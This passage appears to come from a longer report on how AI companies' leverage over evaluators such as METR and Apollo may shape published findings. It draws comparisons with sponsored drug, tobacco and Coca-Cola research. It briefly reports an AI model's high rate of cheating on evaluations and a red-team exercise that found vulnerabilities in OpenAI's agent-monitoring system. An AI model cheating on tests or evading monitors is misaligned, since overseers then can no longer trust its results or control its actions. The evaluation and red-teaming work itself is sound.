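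Even a complete safe harbour would protect researchers only from punishment. A company that has promised not to sue a researcher or close their account can still reject their next application for credits.

### When the provider retires a model

A provider can also unintentionally make a published criticism impossible to check by withdrawing the model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it was ending access to Codex, an early model for writing code. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (2023) that about 100 academic papers had used it. Ending access would have prevented anyone outside the company from rerunning those experiments.

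After complaints, OpenAI said researchers could keep using Codex through the Researcher Access Program. That allowed some of the work to continue, but anyone who wanted to check a Codex result now had to ask OpenAI for permission.

Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. This keeps replication possible in principle, but it doesn't entitle outsiders to run an old model to confirm its failures. Researchers can avoid the problem by studying models they can download, but then they learn little about the systems that only the companies hold.

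### What METR left out, and why

Readers usually cannot tell from a finished report whether its authors softened it to keep a company's goodwill. METR has said that this concern affected two of its reports.

In its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote that its relationships with companies had affected the offer of silent exit and also smaller decisions. It had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it had left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It had also tried not to invite conspicuous comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

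The omissions seem minor, since a careful editor might cut a weak and marginal claim from any report. They would matter more if METR had kept equally weak claims that were favorable to a company, and METR doesn't say in its statement whether it applied the same test to those.

The lack of comparisons probably harms readers more. A government or a customer would want to know which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards. A company that expected to come last might reasonably have stayed away, so a report with rankings may have covered fewer companies. Still, a ranking is one of the few things that could have put commercial pressure on the worst performer.

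The Hugging Face investigators, Wijk and colleagues, also worried about future invitations. In August they gave the additional reason that they wanted to counteract what discourages companies from voluntarily sharing information about serious incidents, and wrote that this affected their judgement when drafting, editing and redacting.

This reasoning is not only self-interested. If OpenAI had regretted inviting the investigators, other companies would have noticed, and the public might have learned less about the next incident. But the argument has no obvious limit. The worse a company's conduct, the more likely it is to regret an honest report, so investigators who reason this way will feel the most pressure to be gentle when their findings are most serious.

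In both reports the researchers stood by their conclusions. Later events offer some support, because critical findings did not end the companies' invitations. METR reported GPT-5.6 Sol's high rate of cheating on 26 June 2026, and OpenAI agreed to the Hugging Face investigation about a month later. On 22 October, eight weeks after the investigators' report, METR published the results of another project at OpenAI. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic also kept working with METR after the May review that criticised Anthropic's evidence on automated research.

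The publication dates don't show when the companies agreed to each project, so some of these invitations may have come before the criticism. METR is also less likely than most groups to lose access, because journalists and officials read its reports and would ask questions if OpenAI dropped it after an unfavorable one. Few people would notice if a company stopped answering emails from a two-person laboratory. And if companies keep inviting METR partly because it is tactful, the invitations don't show that it would have kept its access without that tact.

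Readers of both reports thought the companies had more leverage. One commented on the Frontier Risk Report that evaluators need the relationship more than companies need the evaluation. Another, responding to Wijk and colleagues on LessWrong, listed what OpenAI could do if it disliked the result, such as ending free tokens or lowering usage limits. A third pointed out that the investigators also had some leverage, because OpenAI had already announced their work. That leverage ends when the report is published, but OpenAI can still decide whether to invite them again.

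METR's record supports the first reader's view. By September 2026, METR had listed 22 risk assessments, all done in partnership with the developers except the three on DeepSeek and Qwen models.

### No payment, but free tokens

To limit its dependence, METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it rejects donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In an undated fundraising post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes described a looser rule, under which METR would take donations from individual lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and if such donations made up less than half of its funding.

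Barnes explained that METR has to compete with the labs' pay because judging increasingly complicated safety arguments requires staff who could otherwise work at the labs. Taking the labs' money would be an easy way to afford this, but METR has managed without it. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute.

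METR does accept what it calls "significant free tokens", and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Barnes counted free access among METR's conflicting incentives and noted that several labs provide it continuously, even when METR isn't evaluating one of their models. This ongoing supply seems harder to justify than credits for a particular test, which only cover the cost of examining the company's own product. An evaluator that also uses free tokens for its everyday engineering has more to lose if it displeases the company.

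METR could probably afford to pay for some of the credits it uses. The $400,000 of credits used in the Hugging Face investigation is less than 1% of the money METR raised. Paying would remove one source of pressure but leave less money for other research, and the bill could grow quickly with larger projects.

However, METR could not buy access to an unreleased model or a company's internal records. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR said that companies had given it some non-public access and compute credits, but that it did not yet have formal arrangements with access commitments. A binding promise of access would protect METR's independence more than paying for its own compute would, because the company could not withdraw the access after a critical report.

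Apollo Research, which tests models for deception among other things, made the opposite choice about payment. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation, and Apollo generally asks clients to pay the market rate. It refuses any job where payment depends on the result. It also turns down separate grants and investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation.

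One advantage of Apollo's approach is that each payment has a stated purpose, whereas it is hard to say what a company expects in return for a steady supply of free tokens. It would also let an evaluator without rich donors stay in business. But Apollo's rule protects only the fee for the current job. A client can pay in full for a critical report and then hire another evaluator, and an organization that lives on fees would lose income. In the same position, METR would lose access and data but could still pay its staff.

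Readers can't fully judge these relationships from outside. METR says it discloses any conflicts it can't mitigate in its assessments, but it also applies its confidentiality levels to information about its funding and its relationships with labs. Some of that secrecy is unavoidable if companies are to discuss unreleased models with METR.

### Selection without corruption

Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner (2017) showed in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that a sponsor can mislead a whole field even if every researcher in it is honest and none of them change what they write to please it. The sponsor only has to give more money to people whose methods already tend to produce results it likes.

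Their main example is a group of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Patients who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so many researchers assumed that suppressing the extra beats would save lives. Others wanted evidence on whether the drugs reduced deaths. Drug companies funded researchers who were content to measure the heartbeats, and these researchers sincerely reported that the drugs worked, because the drugs did suppress the extra beats.

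Researchers then counted deaths in a large trial funded by the US government. Debra Echt and colleagues reported in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991) that 63 of the 755 patients who took one of two such drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo, so the drugs had more than doubled the death rate.

Holman and Bruner used computer simulations to study how this can happen. The simulated scientists learn from their own experiments and from each other's, but some use methods that are more likely to favour a company's product. The company funds scientists whose results it likes. Those scientists can then run more experiments, so their results make up more of the evidence everyone sees. The effect grows if the field rewards productivity, because the best-funded scientists then have more influence over who joins.

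A simple calculation shows how strong the selection can be. Suppose every model on the market has a serious problem, and an AI company gives 100 researchers access. Fifty use a strict method, such as attacking each model for weeks, that finds the problem 60% of the time. The other 50 use a lenient method, such as running a fixed list of prompts, that finds it 30% of the time. The company renews access only for researchers who report no problem.

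In the first round, 30 of the strict researchers and 15 of the lenient ones find the problem and lose their access, leaving 20 strict and 35 lenient. After the second round, the expected numbers are 8 strict and 24.5 lenient. Strict researchers now make up about a quarter of the group, down from half, although nobody altered a result or left out a sentence.

The published record changes too. The share of reports that describe a problem falls from 45% in the first round to 41% in the second, and would be 37% in the third. A reader might conclude that the models were getting safer, when only the group of testers had changed.

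Few companies would follow such a crude rule, but a milder preference also has an effect:

| Whom the company renews | Strict researchers after two rounds | Lenient researchers after two rounds | Strict share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those who report no problem | 8 | 24.5 | 25% |
| Those who report no problem, and half of those who report one | 24.5 | 36.1 | 40% |
| Everyone | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Only those who report a problem | 18 | 4.5 | 80% |

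The long-run outcome depends on who replaces the people the company drops. If the replacements are always newcomers, half of them strict and half lenient, the strict share settles at a third under the harshest rule. If the survivors train the newcomers in their own methods, the strict share falls to about 6% after five rounds. This is why Holman and Bruner's point about influence over the next generation matters.

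The calculation assumes that the problem is real. If the models were safe and the strict method produced false alarms, the same rule would drop unreliable testers and improve the research. A company could sincerely believe it was doing this, because a researcher who keeps reporting problems that its staff can't reproduce looks careless to it. Only an outsider with independent access could determine who was right.

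The last row of the table may describe some of what AI companies do now. A security team that wants to fix flaws before criminals find them has good reason to invite back the people who find the most, which could explain why OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with METR. That motive is strongest for flaws a company can fix quietly, and weaker for findings that would delay a launch or cast doubt on how the company trains its models.

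To find out which way a company selects, outsiders would need to know which researchers it had rejected or stopped inviting, and what those researchers had reported beforehand. A list of current partners isn't enough, because it leaves those researchers out.

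## How often research contracts restrict publication

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many of their agreements restrict what researchers can publish, because most are not public. Medicine has better figures. Before a clinical trial starts, an ethics committee reads the plan for running it, called the protocol. Many protocols specify who controls publication, and several research teams have obtained protocols and counted the restrictions.

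A clause in a protocol shows what a sponsor could do, and a university's survey answers show what contract terms it would accept, which may differ from what its researchers have signed. Neither measures how often sponsors actually stop, delay or change a paper, which is much harder to count.

### Clauses in trial protocols

*Constraints on publication rights in industry-initiated clinical trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) examined the protocols of 44 company-initiated trials that two Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994–95, as well as 44 protocols from 2004. The committees gave the researchers access. According to *Industry attack on academics* (Gornall, 2009), the researchers chose Denmark because they could not get protocols in the UK.

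*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) used a much larger sample of 647 protocols from 2000–03 for trials with some industry involvement. Six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada let the researchers read the protocols. The researchers did not ask the companies for permission, because those with the worst practices might have refused.

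A newer Danish study, *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (2021), covers 42 trials that ethics committees approved between October 2012 and March 2013. The researchers obtained the protocols and some related agreements through freedom-of-information requests.

| Protocols | Number | Any restriction on publication | Stronger restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1994–95 | 44 | 91% | 50%: sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript |
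| Switzerland, Germany and Canada, 2000–03 | 647 | 61% | Not counted separately |
| Denmark, 2004 | 44 | 93% | 61%: sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript |
| Denmark, 2012–13 | 42 | 71% | 31%: investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments |

The two lower totals, 61% and 71%, come from samples that include trials run by academics with some help from a company. In the newest sample, 29 of the 32 trials fully sponsored by companies had restrictions, compared with one of the other ten. Many of Kasenda's protocols also did not mention publication rights. Of the 456 that did, 393 (86%) gave the company a right to disapprove or at least review papers. The figure was 92% for company-sponsored trials. The paper's discussion section mistakenly gives the 86% as a share of all 647 protocols.

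When the protocol for a company-run trial mentions publication, it restricts the investigators about nine times out of ten. That figure counts a right to read a draft and suggest changes the same as a right to stop publication, so it doesn't show how often companies can veto a paper. Kasenda and colleagues originally recorded the two separately, but merged them because the wording in the protocols was so ambiguous.

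Gøtzsche's figures of 50% and 61% come closer to measuring how often a sponsor could block publication, but they include trials in which the sponsor only owned the data. An investigator who has kept a copy of the data might still publish, as James Kahn's team did with most of the Remune results. But some lesser restrictions could delay a paper for a long time. Under some of the 1994–95 protocols, a sponsor could demand new analyses if it disagreed with the investigators' analyses, or say that it could not afford the analyses.

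The true share of restricted trials is probably somewhat higher than the counts suggest, because protocols don't always show the restrictions. The binding terms may be in a separate contract, which the committee may never receive, and companies can redact clauses from the protocol itself. Marquardsen, Ogden and Gøtzsche (2018), in *Redactions in protocols for drug trials*, requested Danish protocols from 2012–13 and received 17 with redactions and nine without. In five more cases the companies refused to let the committees release anything. Data ownership and publication rights were among the most heavily redacted subjects, and the researchers could find no legitimate reason for the redactions.

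Gøtzsche took part in all the Danish studies, and a drug industry body formally accused the 2006 team of scientific misconduct. Kasenda's team, which shared no members with the 2006 team, found a similar rate among company-sponsored trials in other countries, so the basic result doesn't depend on trusting one group.

### What US medical schools said they would sign

Universities describe the situation quite differently. In 2004 Michelle Mello and colleagues surveyed the senior administrators who oversee research contracts at 122 US medical schools, and 107 replied. *A Troubling Study of the Contracts Between Medical Schools and Corporate Research* (2005) gives the response rate as 91%, after excluding four schools that did no clinical research.

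According to California Healthline's *Many Medical Schools Allow Broad Pharmaceutical Industry Involvement in Clinical Research*, 93% of the medical schools it covered would not sign agreements barring researchers from publishing negative results. Croasdale (2005), in *Drug trial agreements called into question*, reported that 89% would not let a sponsor revise a manuscript, but 96% would let a sponsor review one for a limited time.

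Sponsors had the power to prevent publication in at least half of the Danish trials, while 93% of schools refuse to let sponsors suppress results. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different countries and answer different questions. Gøtzsche and colleagues note that at least 80% of US medical schools would let the sponsor own the data from a trial at several centres. A school could agree to that and refuse the sponsor a veto over papers, and its trial could still be counted among those with Gøtzsche's stronger restrictions.

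Administrators also have a reason to give respectable answers, and they may not know about every contract. Betty Dong signed a contract that required her sponsor's consent to publish, even though the University of California already banned such clauses.

Schools did less to secure researchers' access to all the data. Duke University researchers had earlier surveyed 108 US medical schools. Duke Health reported that at the median school, only 1% of agreements guaranteed authors independent access to all the results of multicentre trials. In Mello's survey, 17% of schools had been in disputes with companies over access to data.

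### How often sponsors used their rights

Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues (2018), in *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials*, surveyed academics who had worked on industry-funded trials. They selected the 200 most recent trials with full industry funding and at least one academic author, published in seven leading medical journals between July 2014 and April 2017. They wrote to the lead academic author of each trial, and 80 answered at least some of the questions.

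Of those 80, 63 had signed an agreement with the company, and 46 of the agreements included terms on publication. But only three people said the company had delayed publication, and nine reported disagreements with it, which they generally described as minor. One wrote that the company wanted to "postpone and change the wording". Most found the collaboration beneficial, and 67 were still working with the company or would do so again.

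Restrictions may be common but rarely used. This survey can't establish that, because every trial in the sample had already appeared in a top journal, and any trial whose paper a company had blocked would be missing. The Danish trials from 1994–95 have the same limitation, since Gøtzsche's team chose only trials that had led to a publication. Rasmussen and colleagues also heard back from fewer than half of the authors, and 83% of the lead academic authors had other financial ties to the company or similar conflicts of interest.

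Kasenda and colleagues also followed up unpublished trials, so their figures allow a rough comparison of publication rates. By April 2013, 61% of the trials with a documented restriction had a full journal article, compared with 72% of the 39 trials whose protocols left investigators unrestricted. That difference is about four trials in the smaller group, so it could easily be due to chance. Among the 215 trials with unknown terms, the share works out at 56%. The share was 60% for both company-sponsored trials and those run by academics.

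These numbers give little evidence that restrictive clauses stop many papers, but they are a weak test because they don't measure whether a company changed a paper's wording or delayed it for a year. Kasenda and colleagues also did not ask investigators whether anyone had used the clauses against them.

Companies may also have little need for the clauses. In Rasmussen's sample, 87% of the papers had at least one author who worked for the funder. Eight of the surveyed researchers said that the company could comment on their manuscript but had no right to approve it, yet six of their papers had company co-authors. All authors normally have to agree before a paper goes to a journal, so the companies involved in those six papers had something close to an approval right.

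The company often controlled the analysis as well. In around half of the 200 trials, the funder or a firm it had hired analysed the data without any academic involvement. Only 29 of the 80 survey respondents said that academics had the final say on the trial's design. The publication clause alone would not show who controlled the analysis or the design.

### What papers told their readers

Journal articles rarely mentioned these restrictions. Gøtzsche and colleagues found none of the publication restrictions from the 1994–95 protocols in the articles about those trials. Of the 268 articles that Kasenda and colleagues could compare with their protocols, 197 (74%) did not mention the publication agreement.

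Authors' statements about their publication rights were not always reliable. In 25 of the 268 articles, the authors suggested they had been free of restrictions, but the protocols for 18 of those trials gave the company a right to review or reject papers.

Some of the 18 may have an innocent explanation. The parties could have dropped a clause after the committee approved the protocol, or the authors may not have considered a right to comment a restriction. But a reader who relied on such a statement to decide how much to trust a paper would have been misled more often than not.

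Rasmussen and colleagues checked their 200 articles for mentions of confidentiality agreements. Sixteen described one, four stated that there was none, and the other 180 didn't mention the subject. One of the four denials seems to have been wrong, since the article's lead author said in the survey that the data had been "100% embargoed before publication".

In the 2012–13 Danish sample, none of the 30 trials with publication restrictions mentioned them in the documents patients received before agreeing to take part. Many people join trials partly to help future patients, so they might care that a company could delay the results. The researchers who studied the sample had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the files, so they could not publish detailed examples of the clauses.

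### Coca-Cola's agreements with universities

Outside medicine, researchers have mostly had to look for individual contracts. Between 2015 and 2018 the campaign group U.S. Right to Know sent 129 records requests to public bodies in five countries about their links with Coca-Cola. It received 87,013 pages, which included only five research agreements, two with Louisiana State University and one each with the University of South Carolina, the University of Toronto and the University of Washington.

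*Always read the small print* (Steele, Ruskin and colleagues, 2019) compared the five agreements with Coca-Cola's public commitments. The company said the researchers it funded had full control over the design, conduct and interpretation of their studies, were encouraged to publish, and were expected to disclose the funding. It also said it had no right to prevent publication and that its funding did not depend on the results.

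On the whole, Coca-Cola's contracts restricted publication less than many of the drug trial protocols did. The company could comment on drafts, but researchers could reject the comments unless they concerned confidential information. Under the South Carolina agreement, the company could delay a paper by up to 120 days to protect a patent or other proprietary interests.

The 2012 agreement for a Louisiana study of sports drinks is harder to interpret. If the researchers wanted to publish before delivering their final report, the paper "must be approved in writing by both parties", but according to the next sentence, Coca-Cola "will not be approving the content of the publication". Presumably the company could delay publication until they delivered the report but could not demand a different conclusion.

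However, the company could end the study, and the researchers then had to return the sponsor's data and hand over "all work in progress, including incomplete work". The South Carolina agreement let Coca-Cola terminate with 15 days' notice and without giving a reason. A company with these rights doesn't need a publication veto if it sees bad results coming and ends the study before the researchers finish.

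Steele and colleagues found no evidence that Coca-Cola had used its rights to suppress a result. The company apparently dropped one programme at South Carolina with little explanation, but nothing connected this to unfavourable findings. The evidence is limited because it covers only five contracts and universities could withhold or redact documents. Gary Ruskin, a co-author, co-directs the campaign group that requested the documents, though the team posted the agreements online so that others could check its reading.

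Coca-Cola repeated to the BMJ (2019) that it had no right to prevent publication. It also pointed out in Nutrition Insight's *Suppressing science* that the documents concerned research from before 2016, the year it formally brought its principles together. This is only a partial defence, because Coca-Cola said on its website that the same commitments applied to the research it had funded since 2010.

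The clearest problem was that a published paper from the South Carolina project named Coca-Cola as its funder but misleadingly described the support as an "unrestricted research grant". A university official who managed research contracts wrote in an email that the project's studies were not unrestricted, and that several such agreements gave Coca-Cola "a substantial say" in how research was conducted. He added that this was typical of industry contracts and that nothing barred publication.

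The Toronto agreement shows that researchers can sometimes get a clause removed. The draft gave Coca-Cola the right to "review and approve (or reject)" any communication about the grant or the related work. John Sievenpiper, the professor who was to receive the money, objected that this was very restrictive for a supposedly unrestricted grant. After some negotiation, the company settled for a promise to "consult with each other in good faith". Sievenpiper's existing relationship with Coca-Cola may have helped. Researchers who sign without objecting may be accepting terms the company would have dropped.

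### The few public AI agreements

A similar count for AI covers ten METR projects from August 2025 to November 2026 whose terms are public, including the Hugging Face investigation with Redwood Research. Providers had an approval right in six of them and a right to redact, without a general veto, in three. The published terms of the remaining one, METR's October 2025 review for Anthropic, don't make clear whether Anthropic had either right.

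It means very little that six in ten is almost exactly the share of Danish protocols from 2004 in which the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. All ten projects involve the same evaluator, and most were with OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI held three of the six approval rights, on similar terms each time, and Anthropic held the other three. If we count only the most recent agreement with published terms for each of these two companies, the share with an approval right falls from 60% to zero.

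A larger sample gathered the same way would not help much, because the public sees an agreement only when someone is willing and allowed to describe it. Suppose 60 of 100 agreements contain an approval right, and evaluators are allowed to publish the terms of one in ten of those and half of the others. The public would then see 6 agreements with an approval right and 20 without, so approval rights would appear in 23% of the known agreements, although the true figure is 60%.

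This kind of concealment does happen, as the FrontierMath contract showed.

The public sample could also make approval rights look more common than they are. METR discloses OpenAI's approval right partly to warn readers. A researcher who used $1,000 of credits under terms that don't restrict publication has no such reason to mention the terms, and may never do so. We don't know which effect is larger, so we can't say whether the public sample makes approval rights look too common or too rare overall.

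The same problem affects any comparison of disclosure. An AI agreement enters the public sample only if someone discloses it, so the sample cannot show how often evaluators disclose nothing. METR does disclose the provider's rights far more openly than most drug trial papers did, and it deserves credit for that.

The AI cases are more useful than the medical studies in one respect, because they show how companies applied restrictions. METR has described what OpenAI had it remove from the gpt-oss review and how much evidence Anthropic redacted in November 2026. Kasenda's 647 protocols contain nothing comparable. None of the ten METR reports was blocked, but a blocked report would be missing from this sample, just as a blocked drug trial would be missing from the leading journals.

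A proper estimate would need a list of agreements compiled without regard to their terms, like the ethics committees' files. Private evaluators and AI companies have no equivalent. Freedom-of-information laws generally do not cover them but do cover many state universities, so the method that uncovered Coca-Cola's contracts could also uncover AI companies' agreements with academics there. It would still miss METR, Apollo Research and the other private groups that do much of the testing before a model's release.

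## What sponsorship does to published conclusions

Some studies compare the results of sponsored and unsponsored research to test directly whether sponsored researchers reach different conclusions, which counting contract clauses can't show. Most are from medicine, where trial reports usually name the funder and trials in the same area are often similar enough to combine. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers have published hundreds of these comparisons since the mid-1990s. The best-known summary draws on 75 papers that together cover more than 8,000 trials.

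### The Cochrane review

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* is a review from Cochrane, an organization that publishes reviews of medical evidence. Andreas Lundh and colleagues last updated it in 2017, after searching for papers up to 2015 that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with studies that had other sponsors.

| Outcome | Papers combined | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval |
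|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |

A risk ratio is the share of sponsored studies with some outcome divided by the share of unsponsored studies with that outcome. If 50 of every 100 unsponsored studies favour a drug, a ratio of 1.34 means that about 67 of every 100 sponsored studies do.

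The ratio of 1.34 compares how often sponsored and unsponsored studies favour a drug. A narrow win and a large one count the same, so the ratio does not mean that sponsored studies exaggerate a drug's benefit by 34%. It also does not show how many of the extra favourable studies are wrong. If companies only ever tested excellent drugs, the ratio would be above 1 even if every paper were accurate. The ratio is an average over the fields that these papers happened to cover, and it can't be the same everywhere. If 80 of 100 unsponsored studies favoured a drug, a ratio of 1.34 would require 107 of 100 sponsored studies to favour it.

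Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They still wrote that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, a stronger claim than this kind of comparison can support alone.

Newer trials also tend to favour their sponsors. Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, examined 600 highly cited trials, of which 409 had some company funding. The conclusions favoured the sponsor's treatment in 92% of the trials that companies funded alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. This is a risk ratio of about 1.15, although the paper reports an odds ratio of 2.9, which can be misread as a threefold effect. Doctors probably cite successful trials more often than failures, so both percentages are likely to be higher than for trials in general.

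### Where the difference comes from

The most innocent explanation is that companies test products they expect to work. A late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, so a company has good reason to drop a weak drug before starting one. A public funder may be more willing to test an old or doubtful treatment.

Companies can also design a trial to suit their product, by comparing it with a weak rival drug or a low dose of a strong one, or by measuring an outcome on which it does well. An argument over St John's wort, a herbal remedy for depression, shows how hard it can be to say which design is fair. In 1996 an unsponsored analysis of earlier trials found that the herb worked better than a placebo in mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then ran a trial in major depression and found no benefit from the herb. The trial's investigators complained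 that earlier researchers had used inadequate doses of the competing antidepressants. Critics replied that Pfizer had recruited seriously depressed patients, whom even the herb's strongest advocates did not expect it to help.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) separates these explanations from the effect of sponsorship by using the fact that different funders often pay for trials of exactly the same pair of drugs. For instance, Wyeth funded 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

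Oostrom collected 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics and compared only trials of the same drugs. In trials of paroxetine against a placebo, the drug's advantage was 16 percentage points when its manufacturer was involved and 2 points when it was not. Across all the comparisons, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial.

She confirmed that companies do test better drugs and choose weaker competitors, so comparisons that ignore this, including many in the Cochrane review, mix several causes together. But the 49% effect remained after she held both drugs constant. Timing explained little of it, since the effect fell by only 15% when she excluded trials conducted before the drug's approval.

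Differences in dose, trial length, and the patients' age or severity of illness also seemed to explain very little. She estimated that all the recorded features of a trial together explained 4% of the effect, but the margin of error ran from −38% to 45%, so they could still matter a good deal. She had no data on some other features, such as how closely doctors monitored the patients.

Missing trials appear to matter much more. Sponsored trials were more likely to reach a journal if the sponsor's drug had done well, while the link was weak for unsponsored drugs. When Oostrom added the 77 unpublished trials she could find, the sponsorship effect fell by 20%. Many more were probably missing, because her data included results for only 23% of the 163 comparable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If her data covered only a quarter of the trials that took place, accounting for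 all of them would reduce the effect by about 90%. She describes this as a rough calculation, and it assumes that the missing trials resemble the unpublished ones she found. It agrees with Turner and colleagues' work on antidepressants, though the two studies cover many of the same drugs.

Even a published trial may leave out results. The James Lind Library, a history of fair tests in medicine, describes how An-Wen Chan and colleagues compared 274 Danish trial protocols with the reports that followed. Whether an outcome was reported depended on its statistical significance. The investigators denied leaving anything out, despite clear evidence that they had. Other researchers found that successful trials were often published more than once, so someone who counts papers may count the same success twice.

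The last cause is favourable interpretation. Conclusions matched the results less often in sponsored studies, with a risk ratio of 0.83. If 90 of 100 other studies had conclusions that matched their results, about 75 of 100 sponsored ones would. This figure is based on only six papers, but it is the Cochrane review's closest measure of a change in emphasis, which a company's comments on a draft could produce.

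### Why quality ratings miss it

Reviewers of medical research usually rate each trial's risk of bias. They check whether the researchers assigned patients at random, whether anyone could predict the next assignment, whether patients and doctors knew who was getting which treatment, how many patients dropped out, and whether the paper reports the planned outcomes.

On most of these points, Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.25 times as likely to be rated satisfactory on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing which treatment is given. This supports the common defence that companies have the money and experience to run trials well. Siena and colleagues also found that readers could get the full protocol, or trial plan, for 92% of the trials that companies funded alone, against 72% of the others. But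 the data were already available for only one of these 303 company trials, compared with 15 of the other 297.

High technical quality doesn't rule out a sponsorship effect, because reviewers rate risk of bias one published study at a time. They don't usually consider whether the rival drug was a weak choice, and they can't account for trials they've never heard of. Suppose two drugs are equally good and a company runs four flawless trials of its own drug against the other. Each trial has an even chance of putting the company's drug slightly ahead, so the chance that at least one does is 15 in 16. If the company publishes only a trial that its drug won, a reviewer will correctly rate that trial as well run.

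Nutrition research offers a small example. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* covers reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Three of the four reviews funded by the sweetener industry had a high risk of bias, as did 20 of the 23 without industry sponsors. But three of the four sponsored reviews had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 others. Four reviews are far too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably, but the risk-of-bias ratings clearly did not predict which reviews would have favourable results.

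Lisa Bero, a co-author of the Cochrane review, told Medical Xpress (2017) that researchers had "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases". One proposal is to count funding as a separate risk of bias. *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions* supports this for studies of chemical hazards, as the US National Academy of Sciences did in 2014. Critics could object that a sound study would be rated lower because of who paid for it. Supporters answer that reviewers could still include such a study but treat it with more caution.

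### Passive smoking

The gap is much wider in tobacco research. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Bero published *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* in JAMA. They collected 106 reviews and had assessors rate their quality without knowing who had written them. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 (13%) did.

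Barnes and Bero then checked whether the review's quality, topic, year or peer-review status could account for the difference. Only the industry tie was associated with the conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88. The confidence interval ran from 16 to 477, so the estimate is very imprecise, but even the lower end is very large.

This is probably partly because all these authors were reviewing published research. A trial at least produces new data that can disappoint the sponsor, while someone writing a review decides which existing studies to believe. The comparison doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind, though. Tobacco companies could look for scientists who already doubted the danger, just as drug companies could look for researchers who were content to measure heartbeats.

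In one later case, internal company documents did show that a conclusion changed. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes an article on sudden infant death that Philip Morris commissioned. The author first concluded that exposure to secondhand smoke was an independent risk factor. After discussions with company executives, he wrote instead that its role was less well established.

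The author agreed to the change, so the right to publish and approve the final text, which defenders of tobacco funding said academics kept, would not have prevented it. If he had published both drafts, as METR did with its reviews of Claude Opus 4.6, readers could have judged whether the company's arguments justified the change.

### Trials with little or no effect

Other researchers have looked for a sponsorship effect and found almost none. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023) combined eight studies covering 2,725 trials in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*. The studies compared trials within the same meta-analysis, so the trials being compared addressed much the same medical question.

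The measure was a ratio of odds ratios, in which a figure below 1 means that commercially funded trials reported larger benefits. The overall figure was 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.06, which is consistent with no difference. At 0.95, if other trials found that a treatment reduced the odds of death by 50%, commercially funded trials would on average have found a reduction of 52.5%.

This is more consistent with the Cochrane review than it seems. Nejstgaard's team measured the size of a benefit, while many of the Cochrane papers counted favourable findings, and a slightly larger measured benefit can turn a narrow failure into a success. Comparing trials within a meta-analysis also removes much of the effect of companies choosing better products to test.

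It is harder to reconcile with Oostrom's 49%. One possible reason is that her data cover only psychiatric drugs, which may be unusual. Another is that rival companies want opposite results. If Wyeth's trials favour Effexor and Eli Lilly's favour Prozac, a study that groups them as "commercial" may find no bias on average. Oostrom estimated an effect of 83% when she compared company-funded trials with each other, but 39% when she compared them with unsponsored trials.

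The effect also varies by field. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials*, which covers trials from 2013 to 2015, reports more favourable outcomes with for-profit funding in most fields, but no clear difference in diabetes, cardiovascular disease or autoimmunity, or in trials of devices and procedures. In those three fields, the estimates were still higher for trials with for-profit funding, but the differences were too uncertain to rule out chance.

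*Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, another study of cardiovascular trials, gives a ratio of 1.01, very close to the 1.00 that would mean no effect. But companies had funded 88% of the trials in that sample, and the paper includes the caveat that it may have missed an association because there were so few other trials to compare them with.

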